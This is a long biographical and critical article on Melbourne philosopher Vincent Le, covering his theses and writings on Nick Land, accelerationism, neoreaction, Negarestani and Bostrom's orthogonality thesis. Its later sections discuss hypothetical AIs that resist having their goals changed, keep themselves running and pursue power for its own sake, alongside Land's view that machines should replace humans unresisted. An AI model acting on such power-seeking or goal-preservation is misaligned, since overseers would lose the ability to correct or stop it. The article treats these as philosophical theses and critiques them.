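# Vincent Le: career and writings on Nick Land, accelerationism and artificial intelligence

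## Education, teaching posts and the first interest in Nick Land

Vincent Le (also published as Vincent Lê) is a philosopher in Melbourne who writes about the British philosopher Nick Land, accelerationism, and theories of artificial general intelligence, meaning machine intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Le holds a research master's from Deakin University and a doctorate from Monash University, and has taught at both. Neither thesis is about Land, but Le began writing about him while working on the master's thesis, a study of Augustine and evil, and used material from one project in the other.

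### Land, accelerationism and neoreaction

Land, born in 1962, lectured in continental philosophy (roughly, the German and French tradition that runs from Kant through Nietzsche and Heidegger) at the University of Warwick from 1987 until resigning in 1998. Land's only full-length philosophical book from those years, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), is about the French writer Georges Bataille. Land is better known for essays and for the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a Warwick group that included Sadie Plant and Mark Fisher and mixed philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction and dance music. *Land Down Under* (Hurst, 2026), a profile of Melbourne's accelerationists, recounts that Land then moved to Shanghai and did some travel journalism, while the Warwick-era essays, which the publisher Urbanomic collected in 2011 as *Fanged Noumena*, gained more readers. Land also has readers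 in Silicon Valley, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who lists Land as a "patron saint", according to Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

Accelerationism in Land's sense goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push further in the market's own direction. They thought capitalism differed from earlier societies because it loosens what custom and taboo had held in place, a process they called deterritorialisation. According to Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, they ended up advising caution, and Land pushed on without it. On Land's account, capitalism is already a kind of artificial intelligence. Competition keeps producing better technology, which eventually outdoes humans and replaces them, and politics and morality can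 only get in the way. Land also holds that nobody should resist this, but that does not follow from his forecast, since someone could accept every step of it and still want to slow the process down.

*A Marxist heresy?*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, notes that Benjamin Noys, an opponent of accelerationism, first used the name in a 2010 book, *The Persistence of the Negative*. He was describing some French writers of the 1970s who hoped to get past capitalism by making it more extreme. Supporters then adopted the word but soon disagreed about it. Left accelerationists, including Williams, objected that capitalism was no longer delivering the future Land had promised, only slightly better gadgets and a stagnant culture. They wanted to take over the existing machinery of finance, production and logistics and use it for post-capitalist ends, which requires political action. Land thinks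 capital drives technology forward, while Williams thinks it now holds technology back. The complaint about gadgets is much less convincing today, and Hurst attributes the current interest in accelerationism to the rapid progress of AI.

By 2025 the left version of accelerationism had mostly faded. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, finds the word still used in two other ways. Violent far-right groups use it for attacks meant to provoke wider conflict. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that took its name in 2022, holds that unrestricted technological and market growth benefits humanity. Noys notes that e/acc borrows from Land, but Land does not expect humans to be around to benefit from that growth. Le writes about Land's version of accelerationism.

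Neoreaction is separate from accelerationism, though Land belongs to both. This anti-democratic current grew up online around Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin held that democracy does not work, that something like a chief executive with a monarch's powers should replace elected leaders, and that a "Cathedral" of universities and media really governs. Land contributed a long text, *The Dark Enlightenment*, in 2012. Hurst describes the coalition as often openly racist and quotes a line from Land's text that ridicules belief in human equality. Land gives another account of neoreaction's origins in Le's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* (2026). He says libertarians had understood how capitalism works but had no way to get any government to let it work, so somebody had to start again. Yarvin proposed running the state as a corporation, with political power divided into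 shares that owners could trade.

The idea that capitalism needs a new kind of state to protect it is hard to reconcile with the accelerationist view that nothing can stop capitalism. The young Le faced a version of the same problem from the left and turned to theology for help.

### The two degrees and the thesis on evil

Le earned a Master of Arts by research with a 170-page thesis, *Being and evil: philosophy in the shadow of Augustine*, which Deakin's repository posted on 2 October 2018. Le's doctorate dates from June 2024, according to *Dr Vincent Le*, a profile from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Mark Andrejevic and Alison Ross supervised the doctoral thesis at Monash, and it criticises two leading theories of artificial general intelligence for modelling the machine on humans. Le's published biographies do not mention a first degree or give start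 dates for the master's or the doctorate.

The Deakin thesis concerns the old problem of where evil comes from if a good God made everything. Augustine, writing around 400, answered that evil is a privation, a lack of something that ought to be there, rather than a thing God made. *On the Privation Theory of Evil*, a journal article, gives the example that lacking reason is an evil for a human but lacking wings is not, because only reason belongs to human nature. It follows that whatever exists is good so far as it exists, and that something wholly evil would be nothing at all. Augustine's account of what exists therefore already includes a judgement of value.

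Le (2018) argues in *Being and evil* that this model persisted beyond its theological setting. On Le's reading, Descartes, Kant and Schelling each built a new metaphysical system but kept Augustine's equation of being with goodness in order to "repress" evil as a privation. The word "repress" is an accusation, implying that they treated evil as a lack because their systems depended on it, rather than because they had found it to be one.

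Of the three, Descartes fits most easily. In the Fourth *Meditation*, he asks how people can make mistakes if a God who is no deceiver made them. He answers in Augustine's terms that error is a privation, a lack of knowledge that ought to be there, and that it arises when the will goes beyond what the intellect clearly understands.

Le's claim is arguable in Kant's case. *The Form of Evil* (Samet, 2011) supports it by comparing Kant directly with Augustine and finding a deep similarity, since for both of them evil can only be described negatively, as an absence of the reasonable. But Kant also describes evil as a person's choice to put self-love ahead of the moral law, which does not look much like an absence. Given Samet's article, it is also a bit strong for Le to call Augustine's influence "overlooked" where Kant is concerned.

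Schelling is hard to count among Augustine's heirs because, in his 1809 essay on human freedom, he explicitly criticises Augustine's view and insists that evil has positive being. Le has to show that Schelling returns to the privation model after rejecting it. He could argue that Schelling treats evil as a means by which God reveals himself, which would put it back in the service of the good. But this is a claim about evil's purpose, and a reader could accept it while still holding that Schelling broke with Augustine about what evil is.

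Philosophers who attack the privation theory itself usually cite pain, which seems to be much more than an absence of comfort. This objection doesn't undermine Le's thesis, which is about who held the theory, and Le's tone suggests little wish to defend the theory itself.

### Predestination and the first work on Land

In the 2026 conversation, Le recalls starting to write about Land in "2016, 2017, and so on", while working on the Augustine thesis. This is consistent with Hurst's report that Le wrote most of the later book on Land in 2017 and 2018, and with a short course Le taught in 2019 under the book's eventual main title, *Unknown Lands*.

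*Unknown Lands*, a course description from the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy (MSCP), is an early statement of why Le thought Land worth studying. One reason was Land's influence. Land taught Iain Hamilton Grant and Ray Brassier, two of the four founders of speculative realism, a movement that wants philosophy to reach a reality independent of human thought, and many artists and musicians had also taken up Land's ideas. Le compares reading Land to reading Heidegger to make sense of Sartre. The other reason was Le's interpretation of Land's work. Land attacked capitalism until about 1992 and embraced it from 1993, but Le maintains that only the means changed. In both periods, on this reading, Land aimed to attack anthropocentrism, the habit of treating human reason, values or purposes as the measure of reality.

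Kant is a target in both projects. In the Deakin thesis, Kant preserves the goodness of being by reducing evil to a lack, and in Le's account of Land, Kant imposes human order on a world that has none. Le himself connects the two projects more narrowly, through the doctrine of predestination.

Le recalls that left accelerationists kept asking Land's side where human agency fit in, since human decisions seem to make no difference if capital drives history to a fixed end. Le had been reading some Calvin for the thesis. Calvin taught that God has settled from eternity who will be saved, and that nothing anyone does can change it. But Le remembered passages in which people still have some freedom to choose how they feel about this decree. Le applied this idea to capitalism, treating it as the fixed destination and political will as the limited freedom people still have.

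In 2026 Le tentatively adds that humanity cannot leave the track it is on, but can collectively use politics to move along it faster or slower. On this view, containing capitalism altogether would be the limiting case of going slower. Le says this was the point of the Calvinist comparison all along.

The comparison is weak in several places. Le concedes the first weakness, saying that he has no theological expertise and remembers the passages only "very vaguely". His memory may well be wrong. Calvin held that the faith with which the elect respond to God is itself God's gift, which leaves the believer very little choice in the response.

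A bigger problem is that people's attitude to capitalism's destination does not change how soon it gets there, but the power to slow it down does. Calvin, as Le remembers him, gives people only a choice of attitude, while left accelerationists were asking about the power to slow capitalism. If politics has that power, the destination seems less certain, because an indefinite delay is hard to tell apart from an escape. Le needs some limit on how long people can hold capitalism back, and predestination does not provide one.

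In Calvin's theology, an omnipotent God guarantees the outcome. Capitalism has no such guarantor, so its inevitability has to be argued for, and the analogy with Calvinism can only show what agency would look like if the argument succeeded. Le's attempt at such an argument draws on the later work on Nietzsche. Land agrees that the two problems have the same structure, but adds that Calvinism never solved its own. It could neither give up agency nor explain it. He advises starting from providence and treating agency as the difficult part, which is roughly where Le had started.

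The story about Calvin is also a recollection from nearly a decade later, and the abstract of the Deakin thesis mentions neither Calvin nor Land. But the comparison predates the 2026 conversation, since in *Capitalism as Singularity* Le introduces a podcast recorded in 2023 that discussed AI, accelerationism and Calvinism together.

### Teaching and research posts

Le's most clearly dated teaching is at the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy (MSCP), an independent not-for-profit association that has run short courses for the public since the early 2000s. MSCP lists nine courses by Le up to the end of 2025 and has announced another for January 2027.

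| Year | Term | Course |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Summer | Unknown Lands: Introduction to Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy |
| 2019 | Winter | Invaders from the Future: The CCRU's Writings and Their Legacy |
| 2022 | Second semester | Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2024 | Summer | Nietzsche's Will to Power |
| 2024 | Winter | Reason Strikes Back: New Rationalisms |
| 2024 | Second semester | Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy |
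| 2025 | Summer | Putting the Psycho Back in Psychoanalysis |
| 2025 | First semester | The Future in the Making |
| 2025 | Winter | Let the Struggle Begin! Nietzsche on Competition |
| 2027 | Summer (announced) | Schopenhauer's World |

The school encourages its teachers to propose courses on whatever they are researching, so Le's course list roughly tracks his research. He taught first on Land, then on artificial intelligence, then on the Nietzschean themes of his doctorate, and returned to Land in late 2024.

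Le's university teaching is harder to date. The fullest biography, hosted by the New Centre, an online school of philosophy and theory, describes Le as "a tutor and lecturer" in philosophy, art theory and political theory at the University of Melbourne, Monash, Deakin and the MSCP, but gives no dates. Comparing biographies gives a rough order. The one at Art + Australia mentions the master's, current teaching at Deakin and past lecturing at the MSCP, so it was written no earlier than 2019. Urbanomic's *Vincent Lê* dates from the doctoral years and adds Monash. Only the New Centre's biography, written after the doctorate, includes the University of Melbourne. Le may have started there last, but the evidence is thin because contributors' notes often leave things out.

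None of these biographies mentions a permanent appointment. The word "lecturer" does not prove that Le had one, since it can be a rank or just a description of someone who gives lectures. Hurst wrote in May 2026 that Le "teaches casually", which in Australian universities means being paid by the hour or session, with no continuing post. Le told Land in the same year, "I teach at a university", without naming it.

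Le was also a researcher in The Terraforming, a programme at the Strelka Institute for Media, Architecture and Design in Moscow. This ended before June 2024, since Urbanomic called Le a former researcher there while the Monash doctorate was in progress. It is unclear whether the position was a job or a place on a course of study. Le's role at the New Centre is also unclear, as the school's biography of Le names no seminar by Le. Land taught at the New Centre, and its *Spring 2015 seminar season* advertised a seminar by Land on Bitcoin and philosophy and another by Reza Negarestani, whom Le's doctorate later criticised. The school broke with Land in March 2017 over tweets about Muslims and immigrants, around the time Le began writing on Land.

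Le is also a founding editor of Index Press, a small Melbourne publisher of art history and cultural theory. Le and Paris Lettau edited its 2025 collection *One Hundred and Fifty Years of Tragedy: Nietzsche, Art, Philosophy*, which includes a chapter by Vanessa Lemm. Index Press also publishes Le's book on Land.

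## The journal articles on Land, 2017 to 2020

Le published at least five journal articles on Land in these years, while drafting the book on him. He usually supports Land's attack on anthropocentrism and rejects his enthusiasm for capitalism, but the balance varies a lot. Some articles end in criticism, and one is almost entirely a defence.

### *Westworld*

The first article appeared in 2017 in *Colloquy*, a Monash journal. It concerns the television series *Westworld*, in which rich guests visit a theme park full of humanlike robots and treat them as they please. Le begins by using Land to explain why the villains, Ford and the Man in Black, incite the robots to overthrow humanity. Ford helped build the park, and the Man in Black is a long-standing guest. Their behaviour makes more sense if, like Land, they expect machines to replace humans and to know the world without human illusions.

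Le then uses two of the robots, Dolores and Maeve, to dispute three of Land's views. Land expects artificial intelligence to be free of humanlike self-deception, and he believes capitalism speeds up technology. He also describes reality as a process that dissolves every kind of order, which leaves no room for the human desire for stability and self-preservation.

A television script is weak evidence about what machines will be like, since writers give robots human feelings to keep viewers interested. But the other two objections don't depend on *Westworld*. Left accelerationists had already argued that capitalism holds technology back. And if reality only dissolves things, Land needs to explain why so many creatures work hard to stay alive.

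### Land and Brassier on extinction

Ray Brassier co-edited Land's collected essays and shares much of his outlook, but had published almost no criticism of him. In *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?* (2018), Le tries to work out which of Land's ideas Brassier kept and which he discarded.

Land and Brassier share an argument against Kant, who held that people know things only as they appear to human minds and never as they are in themselves. Land objects that this defines even the unknown in human terms. If every thought reshapes reality to suit the thinker, we can meet reality only in death, when thinking stops. Land therefore uses death to test philosophies, accepting only those in which thought will end and the world won't. Brassier uses extinction in the same way. The sun will burn out, and eventually the expanding universe will tear all matter apart, so thought is perishable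 too.

This supports a weaker conclusion than Land wants. If the world will outlast humans, it doesn't depend on them, but they could still be right about it. Brassier knows about the death of the sun from cosmology, which successfully uses human concepts to describe a time without humans.

Land chose capitalism to advance the argument, ignoring Deleuze and Guattari's warning that capitalism also keeps rebuilding order through the family and the state. Brassier instead chose science, which exposes the gap between concepts and the world by repeatedly replacing its own theories.

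In a 2010 talk at Goldsmiths in London, Brassier asked how Land could know anything about the material processes he describes if thought always misrepresents them. Brassier thinks Land avoided this problem by asking what intensifies the process instead of what is true. Brassier also points out that capitalism runs on the ordinary wants of traders, managers and shoppers, so Land has ended up siding with very self-interested humans.

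Le has "no qualms" with Brassier's criticism of capitalism but thinks it is a mistake to give up politics for science. Part of this argument comes from Mark Fisher, Land's former Warwick associate. Fisher thought Land wanted some way to experience death, while Brassier turned it into a problem to think about. Fisher believed people also need a practice that disturbs their everyday picture of themselves, and he looked to art for it. Le agrees that a practice is needed but wants a political one. Le takes the anti-capitalism from the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani, who argued that science that serves capital will not deliver enlightenment. Le concludes that only an effective anti-capitalist politics could free science, but admits to having no space to say what that politics would be.

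Le calls this a "Landian rejoinder", although Land would hate the conclusion. The argument also needs evidence. Le gives no example of a discovery that capital prevented, and science under capitalism has destroyed plenty of comforting beliefs, including the ones Brassier cares about.

The same article has Le's fullest account of Land's neoreactionary politics. On Land's view, elected politicians have to please voters every few years, so they spend on the present and neglect technology. Yarvin's corporate state could plan much further ahead, and would have to govern well to keep its residents, who would be customers paying rent. Le notes the paradox that Land needs a huge corporate state to set the market free. Le thinks Land's alliance with neoreaction is tactical, because other supporters of capitalism believe that it benefits humanity, or at least the West, whereas Land values it for making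 humanity obsolete. Le says the politics has "deeply narcissistic tendencies" because it depends on gratifying individual greed.

Le is much more charitable to Land on race. He says that Land never argues that races are unequal, only that progressives hold their equality as a dogma and treat doubters as heretics. He adds that Land mocks white nationalists too, since racial differences look trivial beside the arrival of a new machine species. But in the passage that Hurst quotes from the same text, Land ridicules belief in human equality, which he would have no reason to do if he only wanted to keep the question open.

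### Numbers and women

In *One Two Many*, Le (2019) explains Land's attempts to write with numbers instead of words. Land distrusted language because it carries human assumptions, and he thought code might carry fewer. Some of his texts therefore break up into binary and machine symbols, so that the reader encounters technology as something not meant for humans to understand.

Land also borrows from mathematics. Georg Cantor proved that any list of the decimals between 0 and 1, even an endless one, leaves some of them out. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable, provided a machine could check the proofs. Land takes both results as signs that reality always exceeds human logic. That is a stretch, because humans found both proofs and can follow them, and a stronger set of rules can prove the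 statement that a weaker one cannot prove. Gödel's limit also applies to a computer running on formal rules, so it gives machines no advantage over people.

Le also discusses Land's use of numerology. In gematria, a practice of Jewish mystics, each letter has a number and words with the same total are treated as related. One version from Land's circle keeps counting after 9, so that A is 10, B is 11, and Z is 35. "Code" is then 12 + 24 + 13 + 14, or 63, and "law" is 21 + 10 + 32, also 63. On Le's account, Land uses numerology to show that people's strongest beliefs and values are as contingent as this match, though a mystic might see a hidden truth in it. But there are far more words than totals, so matches are inevitable, and a match is no evidence of whether anyone's beliefs are well founded.

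Le closes with a better example, the QWERTY keyboard. This early typewriter layout stayed in use because everyone had learned it, and billions of people now train their fingers to use it. So technology can shape people without anyone deciding that it should. Le's summary of the article contains no criticism of Land.

Le returns to this criticism in *Slave, sister, sexborg, sphinx* (2019), published in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*. Le follows four female figures through Land's work: a slave who becomes a lesbian, a sister, a "sexborg" and the Sphinx. Le argues that Land uses all four to attack both anthropocentrism and phallocentrism (the habit of treating the male as the norm). Le connects the slave to the French writer Monique Wittig, who compared lesbians to runaway slaves because they had escaped from a class of people that men control. The sister recalls the poetry of Georg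 Trakl. Land wrote a doctorate on an essay by Heidegger about that poetry.

Le then judges the later Land by the standards of the earlier one, noting that women disappear from the neoreactionary writings and that Land makes concessions to traditionalists who want to restore patriarchy. Land could not easily reply that he had changed his mind if Le is right that Land's aim stayed the same and only his means changed.

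The weaker part is the assumption that the early work was feminist. Negarestani disputes this in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). He argues that in *The Thirst for Annihilation* the feminine is only a blank, a zero that Land uses to dissolve rules and boundaries. Land could use the feminine this way in his attack on Kant without doing much for women.

### Negarestani's ten objections

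In *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) reads Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) as an attack on Land, although the book never names Land. Negarestani had written his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence, but by 2018 he had become a neorationalist and held that general intelligence arises in a community whose members give and revise reasons. Le counts ten objections to Land in *Intelligence and Spirit* and uses *Crypto-Current*, a book about Bitcoin that Land was then posting in draft on a blog, to answer all of them.

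Bitcoin matters to Land's argument because it settles disputes without a judge. A digital coin is easy to copy, so a dishonest owner might spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin instead uses a public ledger, the blockchain, which many computers hold at once. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Anyone who wanted to falsify an old entry would have to redo all the work done since. Land claims that Bitcoin does what Kant wanted philosophy to do, separating reality from appearance, without relying on anyone's opinion.

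Le thinks Land survives all ten objections. Only about three of the answers really work.

Negarestani's main claim is that intelligence requires other people and a shared language. Le answers that Bitcoin establishes what is real without discussion, so giving reasons is only one kind of intelligence, and perhaps an inferior kind. This argument relies on calling Bitcoin intelligent, which Negarestani has no reason to do. The protocol can check whether someone has already spent a coin, and very little else. People also still have to discuss and settle the rules that the machines apply. In 2010 a bug let someone create billions of coins, and developers and miners agreed to abandon that stretch of the ledger. In 2017, after years of argument about block size, some users split off and started a separate currency.

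Negarestani also thinks that forecasts of superintelligence assume too much. A machine that bargains, plots and improves itself would need self-knowledge, which he thinks requires a community. Le replies that Land doesn't hold the usual view of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the dangers of AI, accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Land rejects it. He expects a machine that could reflect on its goals to drop the ones humans had given it and pursue its own improvement. This difference doesn't answer Negarestani's objection, because a machine that revises its goals needs more self-knowledge than one whose goals stay fixed.

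Le has a better reply in connectionism, the theory that complex behaviour can emerge from many simple linked units without anyone writing down rules for it. Today's language models work roughly like this, and they are a much stronger example than Bitcoin. But they learned from vast amounts of human writing, much of it people giving each other reasons, so Negarestani could also cite them in support of his view.

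Negarestani also uses Hume's problem of induction. Past patterns don't guarantee future ones, so he denies that any mind could work by induction alone and says that real minds combine several methods. Le thinks this supports Land, since a variety of methods suggests a variety of possible minds. But a single mind can use all the methods, so their variety doesn't support Land. The objection may not apply to Land anyway, because Negarestani was criticizing the ideal predictor that he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

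Le does better against the charge that antihumanism is humanism in disguise. Negarestani argues that anyone who wants to abolish the human must first decide what the human is, and that antihumanists, like conservatives, mistake some passing traits for a permanent nature. He makes a similar but separate objection to the picture of time as a force that sweeps humanity away. Le answers that Land can accept everything Negarestani says about humans, including their power to remake themselves by reasoning, and still think that something else will surpass them. This reply works against both objections, because a capacity to change doesn't prevent replacement, as when cars replaced horses even though horses were very trainable.

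But Le answers only half of the charge. In Le's summary, Negarestani also accuses antihumanists of tending to support reactionary politics, such as white supremacy and Christian patriarchy. The list of ten omits that accusation, even though Le's *Hypatia* article of the same year makes a similar complaint about Land and patriarchy.

Negarestani calls someone who uses reason to argue that reason is worthless a "greedy sceptic". Le replies that Land, in *Crypto-Current*, accepts that reason can grasp reality to some extent and denies only that it is the sole or best method. This position is consistent, and more modest than the one Le attributed to Land a year earlier, that thought could not grasp reality at all. Brassier had objected to that earlier position on much the same grounds as Negarestani.

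Le's reply about capitalism doesn't answer Negarestani's objection. Negarestani argues that capitalism is not the final form of society, because a community can adopt new norms and replace it. Le answers that capitalism, as Land describes it, is never final because it keeps destroying its own firms and methods. But a system that constantly changes can still be replaced. Le seems to have had similar doubts, writing in a footnote that a different critique of Land's theory of capitalism "can be effectively made" before setting it aside.

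The three remaining objections all depend on separating reasons from causes. Negarestani says that Land finds norms in nature, which would mean that even a rock might count as having a mind. He also says that self-organising systems are not truly intelligent, because they can't choose their own norms. Finally, he says that reason need not care that all life will one day die out, because reason does choose its norms.

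Le responds to all three with one of Land's arguments. Nobody can achieve a goal without pursuing it intelligently, so anyone who wants anything also wants intelligence. Because this goal is always present while particular goals change, Land concludes that it must be the real goal and that the others are only means to it.

The first step is plausible. It resembles instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar subgoals, which Bostrom accepts alongside the orthogonality thesis. But the conclusion doesn't follow. In the Triple Ampersand essay, Negarestani objects that needing oxygen to write doesn't make oxygen what he really wants. The argument also proves too much, because dead agents achieve nothing, so by the same logic everyone really wants to survive. In the *Westworld* article, Le had accused Land of ignoring that very motive. And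 most goals require only enough intelligence to achieve them, not endless self-improvement.

Le adds that anyone who neglected self-cultivation would probably be "selected out of existence". That may be right, but it only predicts who will survive, not what the survivors should want. It also doesn't show why the death of the universe should matter to reason, which was Negarestani's point.

### Negarestani's reply

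Le ends the article by saying that neither humanists nor antihumanists can decide the matter, and that "only time will tell". Negarestani attacks that phrase at length in the Triple Ampersand essay. He wrote the essay to be read aloud and warns that it "is not going to be polite". He names Le's article and gives it one paragraph. He says Le replaces standards of judgement with a mechanism, declares the mechanism beyond challenge, and then treats objections as interference. The rest of the essay is about Land and his followers, and Negarestani does not go through Le's ten answers.

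Le's central argument is that success in competition does not justify whatever succeeds. Market prices reflect scarcity, power and coercion, so a high price or a surviving firm does not prove that anything has improved. He also borrows a distinction from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini between traits that help their bearers survive and traits that spread by accident alongside useful ones. So even if the most successful firms were the most intelligent, Land would still have to show that they succeeded because of their intelligence.

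This criticism is damaging to Land and to Le's argument about being selected out of existence. It is less fair to the article as a whole, in which Le gives reasons over 29 pages. "Only time will tell" can also be an ordinary remark about the future. Events may well show whether machines surpass human reasoning, though Negarestani is right that they can't show whether anyone should welcome it.

Le presses hardest on why all intelligence should have to work by giving reasons, and Negarestani is less convincing here. He answers that intelligence nobody can make intelligible is not intelligence, but this is close to a definition, and Land can reject it. His other, much stronger answer is that a system unable to bind itself by norms has no claim to authority over people. However, this concerns who should have power, not how capable a machine could become. A machine might outperform humans at everything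 and still have no right to rule them. Le conflates these two questions in 2019, when he moves directly from the claim that Bitcoin separates true from false better than people do to the claim that human judgement should give way to it.

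## The Monash doctorate on artificial general intelligence

Le's 2019 defence of Land relied on the argument that every agent must really want intelligence, because reaching any goal takes intelligence. Le (2024) defends a version of this argument, based on Nietzsche instead of Land, in his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Will: Nietzsche contra Rationalist Theories of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Monash posted on 20 June 2024. He criticises the rationalists of the title, Bostrom and Negarestani, in the first two chapters and uses Nietzsche to build an alternative in the last two.

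### Bostrom and Negarestani

The first chapter is a close reading of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. On this definition, a machine could be highly intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

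In his summary for ADM+S, Le says Bostrom claims that people can program intelligence to pursue "any goal of our choosing". Bostrom makes a weaker claim, that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. The difference matters because Le goes on to accuse both theories of overestimating human control.

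The second chapter turns to Negarestani, who thinks no agent could have general intelligence alone. As Le noted in 2019, Negarestani's main influences are Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. A stock example from that tradition is a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. It lacks the concept of red because it doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that calling something red all over rules out calling it green. Knowing this means following rules that speakers can enforce on one another, argue about and change. Negarestani thinks a community of language users likewise sets its own goals and can always revise them, so a machine locked into counting sand forever would not be generally intelligent.

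Bostrom therefore imagines one agent with a fixed goal, while Negarestani imagines a group that keeps changing its goals. Le argues that both assume facts and values are separate. Le traces this assumption to Hume's point that what ought to be can't be derived from what is. Sellars drew a similar distinction between the causes of a belief and the reasons for it. If facts and values are separate, intelligence alone can't give something values, so they have to come from somewhere else. On Le's reading, they come from humans in Bostrom's theory and from humanlike machines in Negarestani's, which is why Le calls both theories anthropocentric.

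The diagnosis fits Negarestani well. He relies on Sellars, and in *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation from the 2018 launch of his book, he and Mackay start by asking what it would mean to speak of an AGI whose capacities at least equalled ours.

It fits Bostrom much less well. His paper opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines. He cites Hume for a different idea, that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, and he says orthogonality doesn't depend even on that. If some beliefs do motivate on their own, a machine might still have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom even allows that there may be objective moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, because a machine could be excellent at planning and lack that understanding. So Le could refute the split between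 facts and values without refuting orthogonality. To do that, he needs a direct argument that all intelligent agents share some goal.

### The will to power

In the third chapter, Le looks for that argument in Nietzsche's will to power. Le calls the result a creative reconstruction, which is fair, since Nietzsche never wrote about AI and the argument comes mostly from notebooks he left unpublished. *Nietzsche’s Will to Power*, a course Le taught at the MSCP in summer 2024, describes the will to power in the published works as a drive in humans, and perhaps in all life, to outdo others and perform greater feats of strength. Le drew a more abstract idea from the notebooks, that power, meaning better cognition, creativity and resources, is fundamental because nobody can pursue anything without it.

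The sand-counting machine, for example, can't count a whole island with one camera, so it needs drones, electricity and storage, and some way to pay for them. Better image recognition would speed up the count, and better planning would help it deal with the tide. It also has to keep running until it finishes, and to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. Nobody programmed these subgoals, and a machine built to calculate the digits of pi would have most of them too. This overlap is called instrumental convergence, and Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal could lead to unlimited acquisition. A machine told to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources just to check again that there were 32.

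For Bostrom, however, the drones are only a means of counting sand. In the 2024 course, Le calls this "weak" instrumental convergence and proposes a "strong" version, in which power is the machine's primary end and counting sand is just what happened to start it pursuing power.

The two machines might behave identically for a long time. But if someone offered each machine far more intelligence and resources on condition that it never counted sand again, Bostrom's would normally refuse and Le's would accept.

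### From means to end

Le holds the strong version because he thinks every goal presupposes power. Negarestani's point about oxygen, made against Land in the Triple Ampersand essay, applies here too, because if the machine stopped caring about sand, it would lose its reason for wanting drones. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these subgoals, though Le uses it throughout. Bostrom's example is that filing a tax return helps with almost any goal, but nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it.

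Bostrom's machine also has a reason to turn the offer down. It has to judge the offer by its current goals, and by those goals a future in which it has stopped counting is a bad one. Bostrom calls this motive goal-content integrity and thinks it is in a sense more basic than survival, since software can copy itself and any copy with the same goal can pursue it. He allows that an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much storage. But in cases like these the change serves the agent's existing goals, and giving up sand-counting for power rarely would.

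Le responded to this point in the earliest version of the argument, the 2020 essay *What AI Wants*. He complains that Bostrom lists his drives as equals and never asks which would win in a conflict. Le ranks them, with creativity and self-improvement at the top and the protection of a programmed goal among the secondary drives. An advanced intelligence, Le writes, "would surely recognize" that its assigned goals are means to the only end worthy of it. But to recognize this, the machine would need some standard of worth apart from its goals, and whether it has one is what Bostrom and Le disagree about.

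The 2024 course answers more carefully the objection that Le's logic would make survival everyone's final goal too. Following Nietzsche, Le says survival is less fundamental than power because it can hinder power as easily as help it. This argument holds only if power is already the measure of what is fundamental. If the measure is how well something serves an agent's other goals, intelligence sometimes fails too. Bostrom points out that an agent with a reliable adviser may not need to be clever, and that thinking takes time and energy. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

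Le also draws support from constitutivism, the view that acting at all requires having certain aims, much as playing chess requires trying to win. In the course, Le reads the will to power as an aim all agents are committed to just by pursuing anything, which would explain why power isn't one optional goal among many. In one of the books Le set, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas defends a constitutivist reading of Nietzsche, but he takes willing power to mean seeking and overcoming resistance while pursuing some other end. A climber who wants a hard climb still has to want to get up the mountain. Power in that sense can't replace an agent's other goals, because without them there would be no resistance to overcome.

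Another problem is what a machine devoted to power would do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal treatment of the question, only partly helps Le. It supports the claim that power is to some extent a convergent goal, with the caveat that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power unless its final goals are known. Drones, for example, would give power to a machine counting sand but would be nearly useless to one calculating pi. A machine with no goal except power might therefore have no way to choose between its options. The paper finds the idea of power as a convergent goal more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones Le worries about most.

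If power is the most fundamental goal of all agents, it is already the most fundamental goal of humans, who still raise children and keep promises though this leaves them with less power. So even if the doctrine were true, it wouldn't follow that an AGI would abandon its assigned goals. In 2020 Le addressed this by distinguishing a lower type, such as humans, who treat power as a means to survival, from a higher type that pursues it for its own sake. That would explain why an AGI might behave differently from humans, but it also implies that an intelligent agent can treat power as a means for its whole life, as Bostrom says.

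### Competition

In the fourth chapter, Le claims that agents optimise their power through competition, and that an AGI might improve itself through a similar process. Le draws on Nietzsche's writings about natural selection, experimental science and the Greek *agon*, the contest in which athletes and poets tried to outdo one another.

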